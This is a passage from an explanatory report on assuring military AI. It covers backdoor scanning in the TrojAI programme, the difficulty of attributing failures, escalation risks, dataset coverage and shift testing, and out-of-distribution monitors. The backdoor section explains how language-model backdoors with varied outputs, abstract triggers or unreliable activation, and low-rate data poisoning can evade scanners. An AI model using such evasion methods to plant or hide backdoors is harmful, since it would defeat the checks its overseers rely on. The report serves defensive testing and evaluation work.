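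Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. It uses gradients, like the evasion attacks described earlier, but searches for a single pattern $t$ that works on many images. Given clean images $x_1$ to $x_n$ and a suspected target answer $y^*$, the scanner looks for the pattern that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i \oplus t),\,y^*) \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(t),$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the pattern to the image and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large pattern. If a small patch makes the model call almost every tank a truck, someone may well have trained it to do so.

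The scanner has to repeat this search for many combinations of classes and, in an object detector, many positions. Reese and colleagues report that several existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to check one detector, while the programme's limit was ten minutes. A newer scanner, ODSCAN, tries each possibility briefly and continues only with the promising ones, which cuts the time to a few hundred seconds. On 594 detectors, its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for older methods adapted to the task.

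### What TrojAI measured

The TrojAI testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Competing teams received some of the models, labeled as clean or backdoored, to develop their scanners. The National Institute of Standards and Technology kept the rest on its own computers and ran the teams' scanners there without network access.

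The table gives the best trigger-inversion scores that Reese and colleagues list for seven of the rounds. These scores are on the same scale as AutoDetect's, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Models scanned | Round | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 |
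| Android malware classifiers | November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 test models. One of the winning scanners, BAIT, also relied on each backdoor producing a fixed sentence. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible start and follows the most probable continuations. A sentence trained into the model stands out because each next word is unusually likely. A backdoor that makes a model write faulty code, in different words each time, would produce no fixed sentence for BAIT to find. This helps explain why Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" despite the perfect score. They point to newer triggers based on abstract ideas or the context of a conversation.

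Less reliable backdoors can also be harder to find. The main language-model test included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Four scanners got perfect scores, and the testers later tried them on 12 more models whose backdoors fell below that level. Their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In a similar experiment with question-answering models, scores dropped by a median of less than 0.05. An attacker who can accept some failures may therefore escape some scanners, but not all. Hershkovitz is more pessimistic and writes that many of the best detectors barely beat guessing when less than 1% of the training data is poisoned.

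The clean models in TrojAI were unusually good, which probably made the scanners look better than they would in practice. The testers trained them to be accurate and to resist adversarial patterns, and left out models that were not accurate enough. False alarms still persisted, partly because clean models learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". A well-chosen patch can fool a clean object detector more than half the time, while a scanner's reconstruction of a real trigger may work only 50–70% of the time. Military models that learned from scarce data may well have more of these shortcuts.

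Real backdoors are also likely to be much rarer than one model in two, so most of a scanner's alerts could be false, as with AutoDetect's warnings. Repairing every suspicious model would avoid having to decide which alerts are right, but repair can also damage a model. In a TrojAI test on traffic-sign classifiers, a simple method that removes some of a network's parameters left the attacks working 24% of the time and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. A more complex method, which corrects the network's internal signals, cut attack success to 7% and kept accuracy on ordinary images at 96% or more. But it had learned from 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored, and few buyers will have such a collection. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders still can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

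### Why an error rarely reveals its cause

Suppose the vehicle detector, which normally finds 90% of tanks, finds only six out of ten one morning. The enemy may have displayed a trigger or attached printed patterns, but the cause could also be new camouflage nets, fog or bad luck. Such a detector will find six or fewer of ten tanks about 1.3% of the time. If an army runs 100 of them and each faces ten tanks, about one will do this badly by chance.

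Even the TrojAI testers, who had built the models themselves, found it hard to separate these causes by behaviour. A network that keeps misclassifying one category may have a backdoor, or it may just be badly trained. Probability theory shows why more errors of the same kind don't settle the matter. If $E$ stands for the observed errors, then

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid E)}{P(\text{malfunction}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid\text{attack})}{P(E\mid\text{malfunction})} \times \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{malfunction})}.$$

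When both causes make the errors equally likely, the first factor on the right is 1, and the errors don't change the odds. An officer who thought an attack was nine times as likely as a malfunction before seeing the errors has no reason to think differently afterward, and neither does a colleague who thought the opposite. In a crisis, staff who expect hostile acts will therefore tend to attribute the errors to an attack.

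NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual changes are more likely to be drift (its term for distribution shift), while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. This is sensible for an office network in peacetime but much less reliable in war. The first snowfall, a new sensor or a software update can change the data abruptly without any attack. The guidance's own examples of drift include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would also be an abrupt change. An enemy who knows the rule can also introduce poisoned data gradually.

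Checking the files and the model is more useful for telling an attack from a malfunction than studying the errors themselves. Engineers can run the images that caused the errors through a copy of the detector saved after testing. If the saved copy makes the same mistakes, recent tampering with the fielded model didn't cause them, and the engineers should examine the images or the original training data. A changed hash or an unexplained ledger entry would point towards an attack, because fog and other natural conditions don't alter files. Finding neither is weaker evidence of a malfunction, since an enemy can cause errors by placing objects in front of a camera without changing any files.

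Proof of tampering doesn't identify the culprit. Hershkovitz notes that states, criminals, business competitors and insiders all have plausible ways to poison data, often without breaking into a protected system. In those cases, investigators may have no record of an intrusion to trace.

### How ambiguity can escalate a conflict

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), the September report on strategic stability mentioned earlier, considers what governments might do in such a situation. RAND Europe wrote it for the British Foreign Office. It concludes from five scenarios that miscalculation and mistrust can arise because it is hard to tell an ordinary malfunction from a deliberate attack, and hard to identify an attacker. The scenarios illustrate how this could happen but can't show how often it would.

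A government that mistakes a malfunction for an attack may retaliate against a country that did nothing, while one that mistakes an attack for a malfunction leaves the enemy free to continue. The danger is greatest where the same command and communications systems serve conventional and nuclear forces. RAND warns that an attack aimed at conventional forces could accidentally disrupt nuclear command, and the other side might take it for preparation for a nuclear strike.

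The case of the Chinese ship shows how bad information could bring two major powers close to a confrontation. There is no public evidence that anyone tampered with the data here. But if a third party had forged the manifest and US forces had boarded the ship, US officials would have believed they were acting on good intelligence, and Chinese officials might have seen a deliberate provocation. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that a state that poisons data only to fool a targeting system may also cause economic losses, civilian harm or escalation.

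The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI has no vulnerabilities fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, although the consequences grow as armed forces come to depend on it. It also argues that physical damage and casualties determine whether a conflict escalates, regardless of whether the weapon uses AI. Participants in its workshop considered an AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region and preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to missile strikes or cyber operations.

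The claim about vulnerabilities is mostly right, since armies have long faced forged documents, decoys and sabotaged equipment. But it understates a practical difference. Investigators can compare ordinary altered software with a clean copy, line by line, but there may be no clean copy if a backdoor was in the training data from the start. The two studies largely agree on ambiguity, as the Atlantic Council also expects that foreign interference will be difficult to distinguish from accidents as AI systems become more complex.

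RAND recommends agreeing on channels of communication with adversaries, sharing information about incidents with allies, and reviewing serious incidents. The channels will be hard to use. RAND also finds that military AI that merely seems vulnerable makes a country's defences less credible, so a government that tells its rival that its targeting software has failed is admitting a weakness. The rival may also not believe the explanation. Reviews can establish the cause more reliably, but they take time. The Pentagon had still not published its findings on the Minab strike after eight months, while a government that suspects an attack may have only hours to decide how to respond.

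## Comparing training data with the conditions of use before deployment

Investigators may need months to establish why a detector failed. Testers usually have more time before deployment and can look for conditions that the training data don't cover. Written records of the data are the easiest to check. Unlabelled images from the area of operations add more information, and labelled images add the most but are the hardest to get.

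### Records and coverage

Dataset documentation describes where a dataset came from and what it contains, including the places, dates, sensors and weather, who labelled the images and by what rules, and any known gaps. Developers often condense it into a "data card" of a page or two. If the card for the vehicle detector lists only July flights over desert, a commander planning a winter operation in a forest can see the mismatch without statistical analysis.

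A summary can also hide gaps, because a dataset with many tanks and many snowy scenes may contain no tanks in snow. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024), a set of slides from Virginia Tech, gives the example of a classifier for huskies and wolves that learned to detect snow because its training images lacked huskies in snow. To find such gaps, developers need metadata that records the conditions for each image.

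Combinatorial coverage is a way of counting the gaps. Suppose the vehicle detector's developers record five factors for each image (season, terrain, sensor, time of day and vehicle type) and each factor has four possible values. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, such as winter with forest, so there are 160 pairwise combinations in all. A dataset that contains 120 of them has a pairwise coverage of 75%. In general, if $U_t$ is the set of possible combinations of $t$ factor values and $D_t$ is the set of those that appear in the data, then

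$$\text{coverage}_t = \frac{|D_t|}{|U_t|}.$$

The percentage means little unless someone also checks which combinations are missing. A dataset with no winter images can still cover up to 90% of the 160 combinations, because only 16 of them include winter, one for each value of the other four factors.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed comparing two datasets directly. If $S_t$ is the set of combinations in the training data and $T_t$ the set in the field, the share of field combinations missing from training is

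$$\frac{|T_t \setminus S_t|}{|T_t|}.$$

A winter operation can involve 112 of the 160 combinations: the 16 that include winter and the 96 that don't involve season. The dataset without winter images lacks those 16, which are only 14% of the 112, but every image from the operation will contain four of them.

Coverage also does not measure quantity. Each image contains ten pairwise combinations, so 16 well-chosen images can contain all 160, but that is too few to train a good detector. Conversely, a large dataset can have low coverage. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, part of the documentation for a Pentagon-funded software library, points out that 100,000 images from one afternoon at one place may cover far less than 5,000 from deliberately varied conditions.

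The same library has a "balance" score, which measures how well a recorded condition predicts the label. If every tank picture came from one sensor and every truck picture from another, the score would be 1, and a model could tell the vehicles apart by the sensor. If the sensor were unrelated to the label, the score would be about 0. The library also calculates the score for each class separately, because a factor such as time of day can have a low overall score even when every picture of one rare vehicle was taken at dawn.

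### How well coverage predicts accuracy

Some of the evidence comes from images of aircraft in California. According to the Virginia Tech slides, a model trained on images from the south of the state did worse on images from the north, but a model trained on northern images did not do worse on southern ones. The northern images contained 98% of the southern combinations, while the southern images contained 88% of the northern ones. So the model with more gaps in its training data lost accuracy, as the theory predicts. But this is a single pair of regions, and a random guess about which model would lose accuracy would be right half the time.

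In a more detailed experiment, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. Their paper, *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, has the same title as the slides. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, its average brightness, and its position on a map with 25 regions. An autoencoder produced the map by compressing each image to a few numbers. The table treats the rotated digits as the field images and calls an image "covered" if every pair of its factor values also appeared in the upright digits.

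| Rotation | Accuracy | Field combinations missing from training | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

Accuracy collapsed, but the share of missing combinations stayed between 5% and 10%, so it did not indicate how bad the results would be. The reverse measure, the share of training combinations that no longer appeared among the rotated digits, rose from 4% to 28% as accuracy fell. Cody and colleagues take this as evidence against critics who say that coverage is unrelated to error. The reverse measure could give an army false alarms, though, because a mission confined to one well-photographed valley would also leave out most of the training combinations without being any harder for the detector.

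Coverage was better at picking out difficult images. At every angle, the network did worse on images with a missing combination, so these images would suit a demanding test. But the network also did poorly on covered images at 90 degrees, reading only 21% of them correctly, when guessing would give about 10%. The calculation also used two factors that depend on knowing the digit, so an army would have to label its field images before repeating the calculation on them.

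### Comparing old and new images

If reconnaissance has supplied unlabelled images from the area of operations, testers can compare them with the training images using a two-sample test. The test measures the difference between the two sets and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Many statisticians treat this frequency, called the p-value, as evidence of a shift if it is below 5%.

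The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Steier and colleagues recommend for cybersecurity data, compares one feature at a time. For the average brightness of image tiles, it finds the brightness level where the share of darker tiles differs most between the two sets. If 80% of desert tiles but only 30% of snowy ones are darker than some level, the largest gap is at least 50 percentage points. With many features, false alarms accumulate, and 200 tests at the 5% level will produce about ten by chance. Testers can require a much lower p-value for each test, but then they may miss small shifts. Testing features separately will also miss a change that affects only the relationship between them, such as noise that now appears in all of a sensor's channels at once.

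Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. A pretrained network first turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, which ideally puts similar images close together. The similarity $k$ of two embeddings is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows:

$$k(a,b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If $x$ and $x'$ are training images, $y$ and $y'$ are field images, and a bar denotes an average over pairs, then

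$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}.$$

Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between two training images, 0.6 between two field images, and 0.5 between a training image and a field image. The difference between the two sets is then 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. To check whether 0.2 is unusual, the software mixes all the images, splits them at random into two new sets and repeats the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If ten of those splits give 0.2 or more, the p-value is about 1%. Because the method compares pairs of images, doubling the number of images roughly quadruples the computation.

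Testers can also train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. They label every training image "old" and every field image "new", train the classifier on part of this collection and test it on the rest. If the held-out part is half old and half new, 50% accuracy means the classifier found no difference, while 100% means it separated the two sets completely. With 400 held-out images, chance alone moves the result by about 2.5 percentage points, so 53% would be weak evidence of a shift. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* describes a version that reports the same 0.5-to-1 score AutoDetect's developers used.

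A difference between the sets may be harmless. The classifier might tell old images from new ones by a date stamp in the corner, which the vehicle detector ignores. With enough images, a test will also find differences too small to matter, so one of the library's tests treats every batch as if it held no more than 75 images.

Testers can avoid some irrelevant alarms by comparing the detector's uncertainty on the old and new images, because a change in lighting that doesn't affect its uncertainty won't raise an alert. However, this approach misses confident mistakes like those of the Air Force's target recogniser.

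Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that there is none. The field sample may be too small, or the embedding may not represent the feature that matters, such as whether a tank still has its turret. The library's measure of the distance between datasets, which runs from 0 to 1, has the same weakness. DataEval's *Divergence* recommends calculating it before deployment and treats a score near 0 as confirmation that the training data cover the field data well. But a poor embedding can also produce a score near 0, which the page itself lists as a limitation. The page also gives no principled threshold for a high score.

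Tests on whole batches can overlook rare objects. Twenty pictures of an unfamiliar launcher among 10,000 field images will barely change an average, so finding them requires methods that flag individual inputs. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because before a war reconnaissance aircraft may photograph only what is visible from outside the border, and the enemy's vehicles may be in their garages. Tamang and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on best practice for detecting shifts in complex data such as images.

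### Estimating accuracy without labels

Even a reliable test for shift doesn't measure how many tanks the detector will miss. Some methods estimate this number from unlabelled field images, but each depends on an assumption about what has changed.

The simplest method uses the detector's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy, so a detector that is 90% confident on average is estimated to be 90% accurate. This assumes that the detector is still calibrated in the field, which may not be true. For the Air Force recogniser, the method would have estimated an accuracy of about 90%, when the actual accuracy was about 25%.

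Reweighting starts from labelled test results and adjusts them to the mix of conditions in the field. Suppose the detector finds 95% of tanks in desert and 60% in forest, and 90% of the test tanks stood in desert. The overall detection rate is 91.5%. If reconnaissance suggests that 70% of the tanks in the area of operations are in forest, the expected rate is

$$0.3 \times 95\% + 0.7 \times 60\% = 70.5\%.$$

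Reweighting test results to match field conditions assumes that a tank in a forest is as hard to find in the field as it was in the test. The field conditions must also occur in the test data. If the test included no snow, there are no snow results to reweight.

For pure label shift, testers can work backwards from the number of alerts. The share of tiles that produce an alert is $a = \pi d + (1-\pi)f$, where $\pi$ is the share of tiles with a tank, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Rearranging gives

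$$\pi = \frac{a-f}{d-f}.$$

The vehicle detector has $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$. If it raises alerts on 1.089% of field tiles, the estimate of $\pi$ is 0.1%, or ten tanks in 10,000 tiles, and the detector's precision is about 8%. These figures are correct for the earlier example in which the tanks withdrew. The sample has to be large because the number of alerts in 10,000 tiles varies by about ten by chance. A million tiles would give a usable estimate.

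The method gives badly wrong estimates if the sensor has changed too. In the earlier example, the new sensor cut the detection rate to 60% and raised the false-alarm rate to 3%. With ten tanks in 10,000 tiles, the detector would raise alerts on 3.06% of the tiles. Testers who assumed that the old rates held would calculate that 2.3% of the tiles contained tanks and that precision was 68%. The true precision would be 2%. The formula counts all the extra false alarms as extra tanks, and testers can't detect this mistake from the alert count.

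### Why similar images can't guarantee accuracy

These failures are examples of a general limit. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper bound on the error of a model $h$ that gives one of two answers:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{field}}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\text{inputs}} + \lambda.$$

The term $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the model's error on the distribution that supplied the training data. The divergence $d_{\text{inputs}}$ measures how different the inputs are in the two domains. Two models of the same type as $h$ may disagree with each other at different rates on training-domain images and on field images, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those rates that any pair can produce. The term $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of errors on the two domains that any single model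 of that type can achieve.

The proof compares $h$ with that best model, $h^*$. The field error of $h$ is at most the field error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two models disagree in the field. That rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\text{inputs}}$ higher than their disagreement rate on the training domain. On the training domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where $\lambda$ is the sum of $h^*$'s errors in the two domains. If the training-domain error is 2%, half the divergence is 10 percentage points and $\lambda$ is 3%, the field error is at most 15%.

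The classifier that separates old images from new can be used to roughly estimate the divergence. If its accuracy is $A$ on equal numbers of old and new images, half the divergence is about $2A - 1$, so 50% accuracy adds nothing to the bound and 60% adds 20 percentage points. This estimate may be too low, because a better classifier might find more differences and the exact bound is defined over a richer set of classifiers.

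In practice the bound rarely gives a useful number for a modern network. A version for finite samples adds an allowance for chance that depends on how flexible the models are. If the models have a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of 1,000 and there are 10,000 unlabelled images from each domain, the allowance alone is more than 500%, although no error rate can exceed 100%. The bound is more useful as a list of what testers need to know.

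Training-domain labels are enough to estimate $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$, and unlabelled images are enough to estimate $d_{\text{inputs}}$. But $\lambda$ includes an error rate in the field, which nobody can calculate without correct labels for the field images. Suppose 30% of the training-domain images show the civilian truck from the earlier example of concept shift, and the system labels every image correctly. The field images look the same, but an armed group now uses all those trucks to carry rockets. The training-domain error and the divergence are both zero, yet the system mislabels every truck in the field, so its field error is 30%. $\lambda$ is also 30%, because any single model must give the trucks the same label in both places and will therefore be wrong about them in one of them.

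If the trucks had stayed in civilian use, every field image would have been the same, but the system would have made no errors. A method that uses only the images must therefore give the same result in both cases, and in one of them certifying that the system performs well would be wrong. Comparing inputs can expose a mismatch, but it can't certify a system by itself.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that a model can fail on field inputs that are hard to distinguish from its training inputs, even when the shift is purely covariate, meaning that the correct answer for each input never changes. In the paper's example, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, whose correct answer is always 0, and the field inputs are the even-numbered points, whose correct answer is always 1. No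 point's correct answer changes, because no point is in both sets. If the points are close together, the two sets are almost indistinguishable to the simple models in the example, but a model trained on one set is wrong about nearly all of the other.

Exact repeats are also rare among real photographs, so the assumption is less restrictive than it seems. The paper also shows that reweighting training images to resemble field images can greatly improve a new model or make it much worse, and that it may be impossible to tell which from the available data.

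Both papers concern worst-case guarantees, and real images of tanks are seldom as unfavourable as the points on the line. A tank keeps the same label under snow, and an analyst who can recognise tanks in both desert and snow has some reason to think that one model could do so too, which would make $\lambda$ small. That is a reasonable basis for using a detector when labelled images are lacking. However, it depends on knowledge about tanks, and it would fail for the trucks because nobody knows who is driving them.

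### Testing on labelled field images

Labelled images from the field avoid the problem with $\lambda$, because testers can measure the error directly. A surprisingly small number can support a useful claim. Suppose testers show the detector 59 tanks, chosen independently from the conditions of use, and it finds all of them. If its true detection rate were only 95%, the chance of this would be

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048,$$

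and a lower rate would make it smaller still. The testers can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the detection rate is at least 95%. To support a claim of 99% they would need 299 successes in a row. If they want to allow one failure and still claim 95%, they need 93 trials.

Analysts have to label about 5,900 tiles to find 59 tanks when one tile in 100 contains a tank, and they would have to label about 59,000 after the tanks withdrew. They can't save time by checking only the detector's alerts, because that would leave out the tanks it missed. Even a detector with a true detection rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of finding all 59 tanks, so the rule would reject nearly half of such detectors.

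The trials must be independent. Fifty-nine frames from one flight over one parked tank show almost the same scene and count for little more than a single trial. DataEval's code repository includes a tool that finds near-duplicate images, which often come from repeated collection at one place and inflate scores.

The claim also covers only the conditions the testers sampled. To test each of four seasons separately, testers need 236 trials. To give each of the 160 pairwise combinations 59 trials, they need at least 944 images, even if every image counts towards ten combinations. A detector that succeeds 99% of the time would fail on about nine of those images, and each failure would leave ten combinations without a failure-free record. To get assurance about every combination, testers must therefore accept some failures and collect even more images. Otherwise, they can concentrate on the combinations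 that matter most for the mission.

Labelled field images are also valuable for training. The Virginia Tech slides report that retraining on a few images chosen to fill coverage gaps gave higher accuracy than retraining on the same number of random ones. Developers therefore have to decide which images to train on and which to keep for testing. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a presentation from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), warns testers that they will almost certainly split the training and test data wrongly the first time, and advises them to save some data for later.

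### JATIC and DataEval

The same office runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme that gives Pentagon testers common software for this work. *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (Bennet, 2022) reports that the office asked companies for prototypes in November 2022. According to the 2024 presentation, the programme was then focused only on testing models, not whole weapon systems or the people using them, and was starting with image classification and object detection. The presentation lists testers' lack of experience as a key problem. The office wants testers without expertise in machine learning to be able to reach an "~80-90% solution".

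JATIC's tools include Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which test models against attacks and are associated with DARPA's GARD programme. The Natural Robustness Toolkit alters images to simulate realistic changes in sensors and conditions. RealLabel uses a model's outputs to find possible errors in the labels, and Gradient produces test reports as PowerPoint slides.

DataEval (2026), part of JATIC, is an open-source library for developing and checking computer-vision datasets, in version 1.1.0 as of August 2026. It can measure coverage and balance, find duplicates, flag unusual individual images, and run two-sample tests such as MMD and a classifier trained to tell old images from new ones. Its coverage tool looks for images in sparse regions of an embedding space, so it can find gaps in conditions that nobody recorded, but the results depend on the embedding. The library doesn't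 test resistance to adversarial attacks, so a detector trained on a dataset that passes every check could still be vulnerable to a printed patch.

The public examples of its use are demonstrations. In DataEval's *Testing and evaluation engineer workflow*, a model has been trained to recognise types of power plant, but the field images include a solar farm and the training data had none. The software flags the solar farm, and the tester treats this as a reason to retrain. *JATIC Capability Demonstration* (Payne, 2024), a Pentagon video, shows a junior tester and an experienced developer using JATIC tools on VisDrone, a public collection of drone images. In *Overview of the CDAO JATIC program*, Elliot and Mehmood promise lessons from tests of critical AI systems, including how to measure data drift, which suggests that the office has used such methods on real systems. Neither demonstration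 shows how often the software's warnings predict a loss of accuracy in military use, which a commander would need to know.

The Pentagon now wants tests for other kinds of AI as well. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that the Defense Innovation Unit asked industry in March for a system that can test any model from any contractor. The system should simulate failing networks, run automated attacks, and compare the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Such tests would suit decision-support systems better than image tools do, since a planner can correct a language model's mistake or be misled by it. Someone would still have to decide which conditions to test, and the request includes identifying which capabilities matter for a given mission.

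### Who chooses the factors

Every coverage figure depends on which factors someone chose to list. Suppose a dataset contains all 160 pairwise combinations of the five factors, so its coverage is 100%. An analyst then points out that the list omits battle damage, which also has four levels, and that every vehicle in the dataset is intact. Adding this sixth factor creates 80 more combinations, of which the dataset contains 20. The same dataset now covers 180 of 240 combinations, or 75%.

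In their digit experiment, Cody and colleagues found that coverage no longer had any relation to error when they left out one factor, the autoencoder's map. The other three factors barely change when a digit is rotated, so by those measures the rotated digits looked fully familiar. Someone who knew the digits would be rotated could have added the angle as a factor, but in war the enemy may be the only one who knows what will change.

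Developers tend to build the list of expected conditions from those they recorded. A contractor also has a commercial reason to prefer factors that its data cover well. Pilots, intelligence analysts and people who have fought in the region are more likely to think of tyres on aircraft wings or rockets in civilian trucks, so they should help write the list before anyone calculates what percentage of it the data cover. Independent testers can then check the data against the list. For a system that proposes targets from a database, the list should include the age of each record, which was the decisive factor in the reported account of the Minab strike.

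Experiments can show which factors on the list deserve the most effort. In another study in the Virginia Tech slides, researchers trained models on RarePlanes, a collection of overhead aircraft images, and varied which conditions the training data included. Leaving out a type of landscape or an hour of the day made a clear difference to performance, with p-values of 0.003 or less. Image resolution had a weaker effect. The evidence for season was mixed, with p-values from 0.04 to 0.15, and the researchers found no significant effect for the camera's viewing angle.

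Other armies shouldn't copy that ranking, because an effect that is absent within one dataset's range of angles may appear outside it. The Air Force recogniser failed after a change that included a move from slanted to nearly overhead views. The method also works only for recorded conditions that vary within the data. For example, an experiment on RarePlanes can't measure the effect of tyres on wings unless some of the aircraft in the dataset have tyres on their wings.

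Embeddings partly protect against an incomplete list, because they may register a change that the metadata doesn't record, but they can't cover a condition that hasn't yet occurred. The slides sensibly suggest responding to known gaps by using another model with better coverage, collecting or simulating the missing data, or warning operators to supervise the system more closely when it enters a gap.

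Good documentation also creates a security problem. Friendly troops can use a data card that lists every missing combination to judge when to distrust the detector, but an enemy who obtained the card could use it to choose when to attack. Lanus and colleagues propose summarising the data before sharing them, and raise the possibility that an adversary could use gaps in coverage to direct poisoning attacks. An army therefore has reason to protect the list of gaps as carefully as the images, while still giving it to the operators who need it.

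## Recognising unfamiliar inputs during operations

No list of conditions is complete, so developers can also add a monitor that checks each input while the system runs and raises an alert if the input looks unlike the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, works on it with the Pentagon. SEI's *Out of Distribution Detection* gives the example of a surveillance system that learned to identify vehicles in deserts and starts mistaking civilian vehicles for military targets when it is used in snowy mountains. A good monitor would warn the operators on the first day there, even if the system's confidence scores stayed high.

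### Scoring a single input

A monitor calculates a score for each input and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the probability of the top class. If a network gives an image a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, it turns these scores into probabilities with

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the monitor raises an alert if the largest $p_k$ is below, say, 80%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that this method still competes well with more complicated ones.

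The probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores, which discards some information. If an image scores 8 for tank and 4 each for truck and car, the probability of a tank is 96%. An unfamiliar object that scores 4, 0 and 0 also gets 96%, although the network found much less evidence for every class. The energy score preserves this difference:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

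The energy is about −8 for the first image and −4 for the unfamiliar object, and a higher energy means a less familiar input. Shah (2026) found in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* that fine-tuning a network with an energy-based objective worked best of six methods on pictures of plant diseases. But the snow-covered barn described earlier has a high tank score, so its energy would also be low and the monitor would treat it as familiar.

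Other monitors use an embedding, in this case the numbers that the network computes just before its final scores. If $v$ is the embedding of a new image, and $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training embeddings for class $k$, the Mahalanobis distance to that class is

$$d_k = \sqrt{(v-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(v-\mu_k)}.$$

The covariance matrix adjusts the distance for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose one feature of tank images has a standard deviation of 1, another has a standard deviation of 5, and the two are uncorrelated. A new image that differs from the mean by 5 on the first feature alone is at distance 5, while the same difference on the second feature alone gives a distance of 1.

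*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) applies this distance to drones' radio signals. The classifier rejects a signal as unknown if its distance to the nearest class exceeds that class's average distance by more than three standard deviations. If the distances follow a normal distribution, this rejects only about one in 740 signals from known drones. A simpler method, which assumes no particular distribution, measures the distance to the nearest training example. The system must store the training embeddings and search them for every new input, which may take more memory and computing power than a small drone has.

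Developers can also run several separately trained models and measure how much they disagree. If model $m$ of $M$ gives probabilities $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is their average, the disagreement is

$$D = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

Suppose ten models all give an image a 50% chance of being a tank and a 50% chance of being a truck. The image is ambiguous, but the predictions are identical, so $D$ is 0. If five models instead give a 100% chance of a tank and five give a 100% chance of a truck, the average is still 50–50, but $D$ is 1. Training tends to make the models' predictions agree on inputs like the training data, but less so on other inputs.

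The models can be of different kinds. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) checks a detector against SAM3, a general image model that finds objects named in a prompt. When the detector reports a tank, the software prompts SAM3 with "tank" and flags the object if SAM3 doesn't find one in the same place. This could catch the barn, but not a new launcher that both models mistake for a tank.

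*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that an object detector may fail to report an unknown object, because training teaches it to ignore everything outside its classes. A monitor that scores only reported objects would then miss the object too. Such a monitor would not have helped against the Marines under the cardboard box if the detector classified the box as background. Scoring the whole frame avoids this problem, but a small object may barely change the frame's embedding.

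### What an alert is worth

Suppose a drone records 10,000 frames, and 100 of them show something unfamiliar. The monitor catches 95% of these and raises false alarms on 5% of the other 9,900.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar frame | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar frame | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All frames | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts (16%) are right. The absence of an alert is more informative because it lowers the chance that a frame is unfamiliar from 1% to about 0.05%. With a stricter threshold, the monitor might catch 60% of the unfamiliar frames and raise false alarms on 0.5% of the others. About 55% of its roughly 110 alerts would then be right, but it would miss 40 unfamiliar frames instead of 5.

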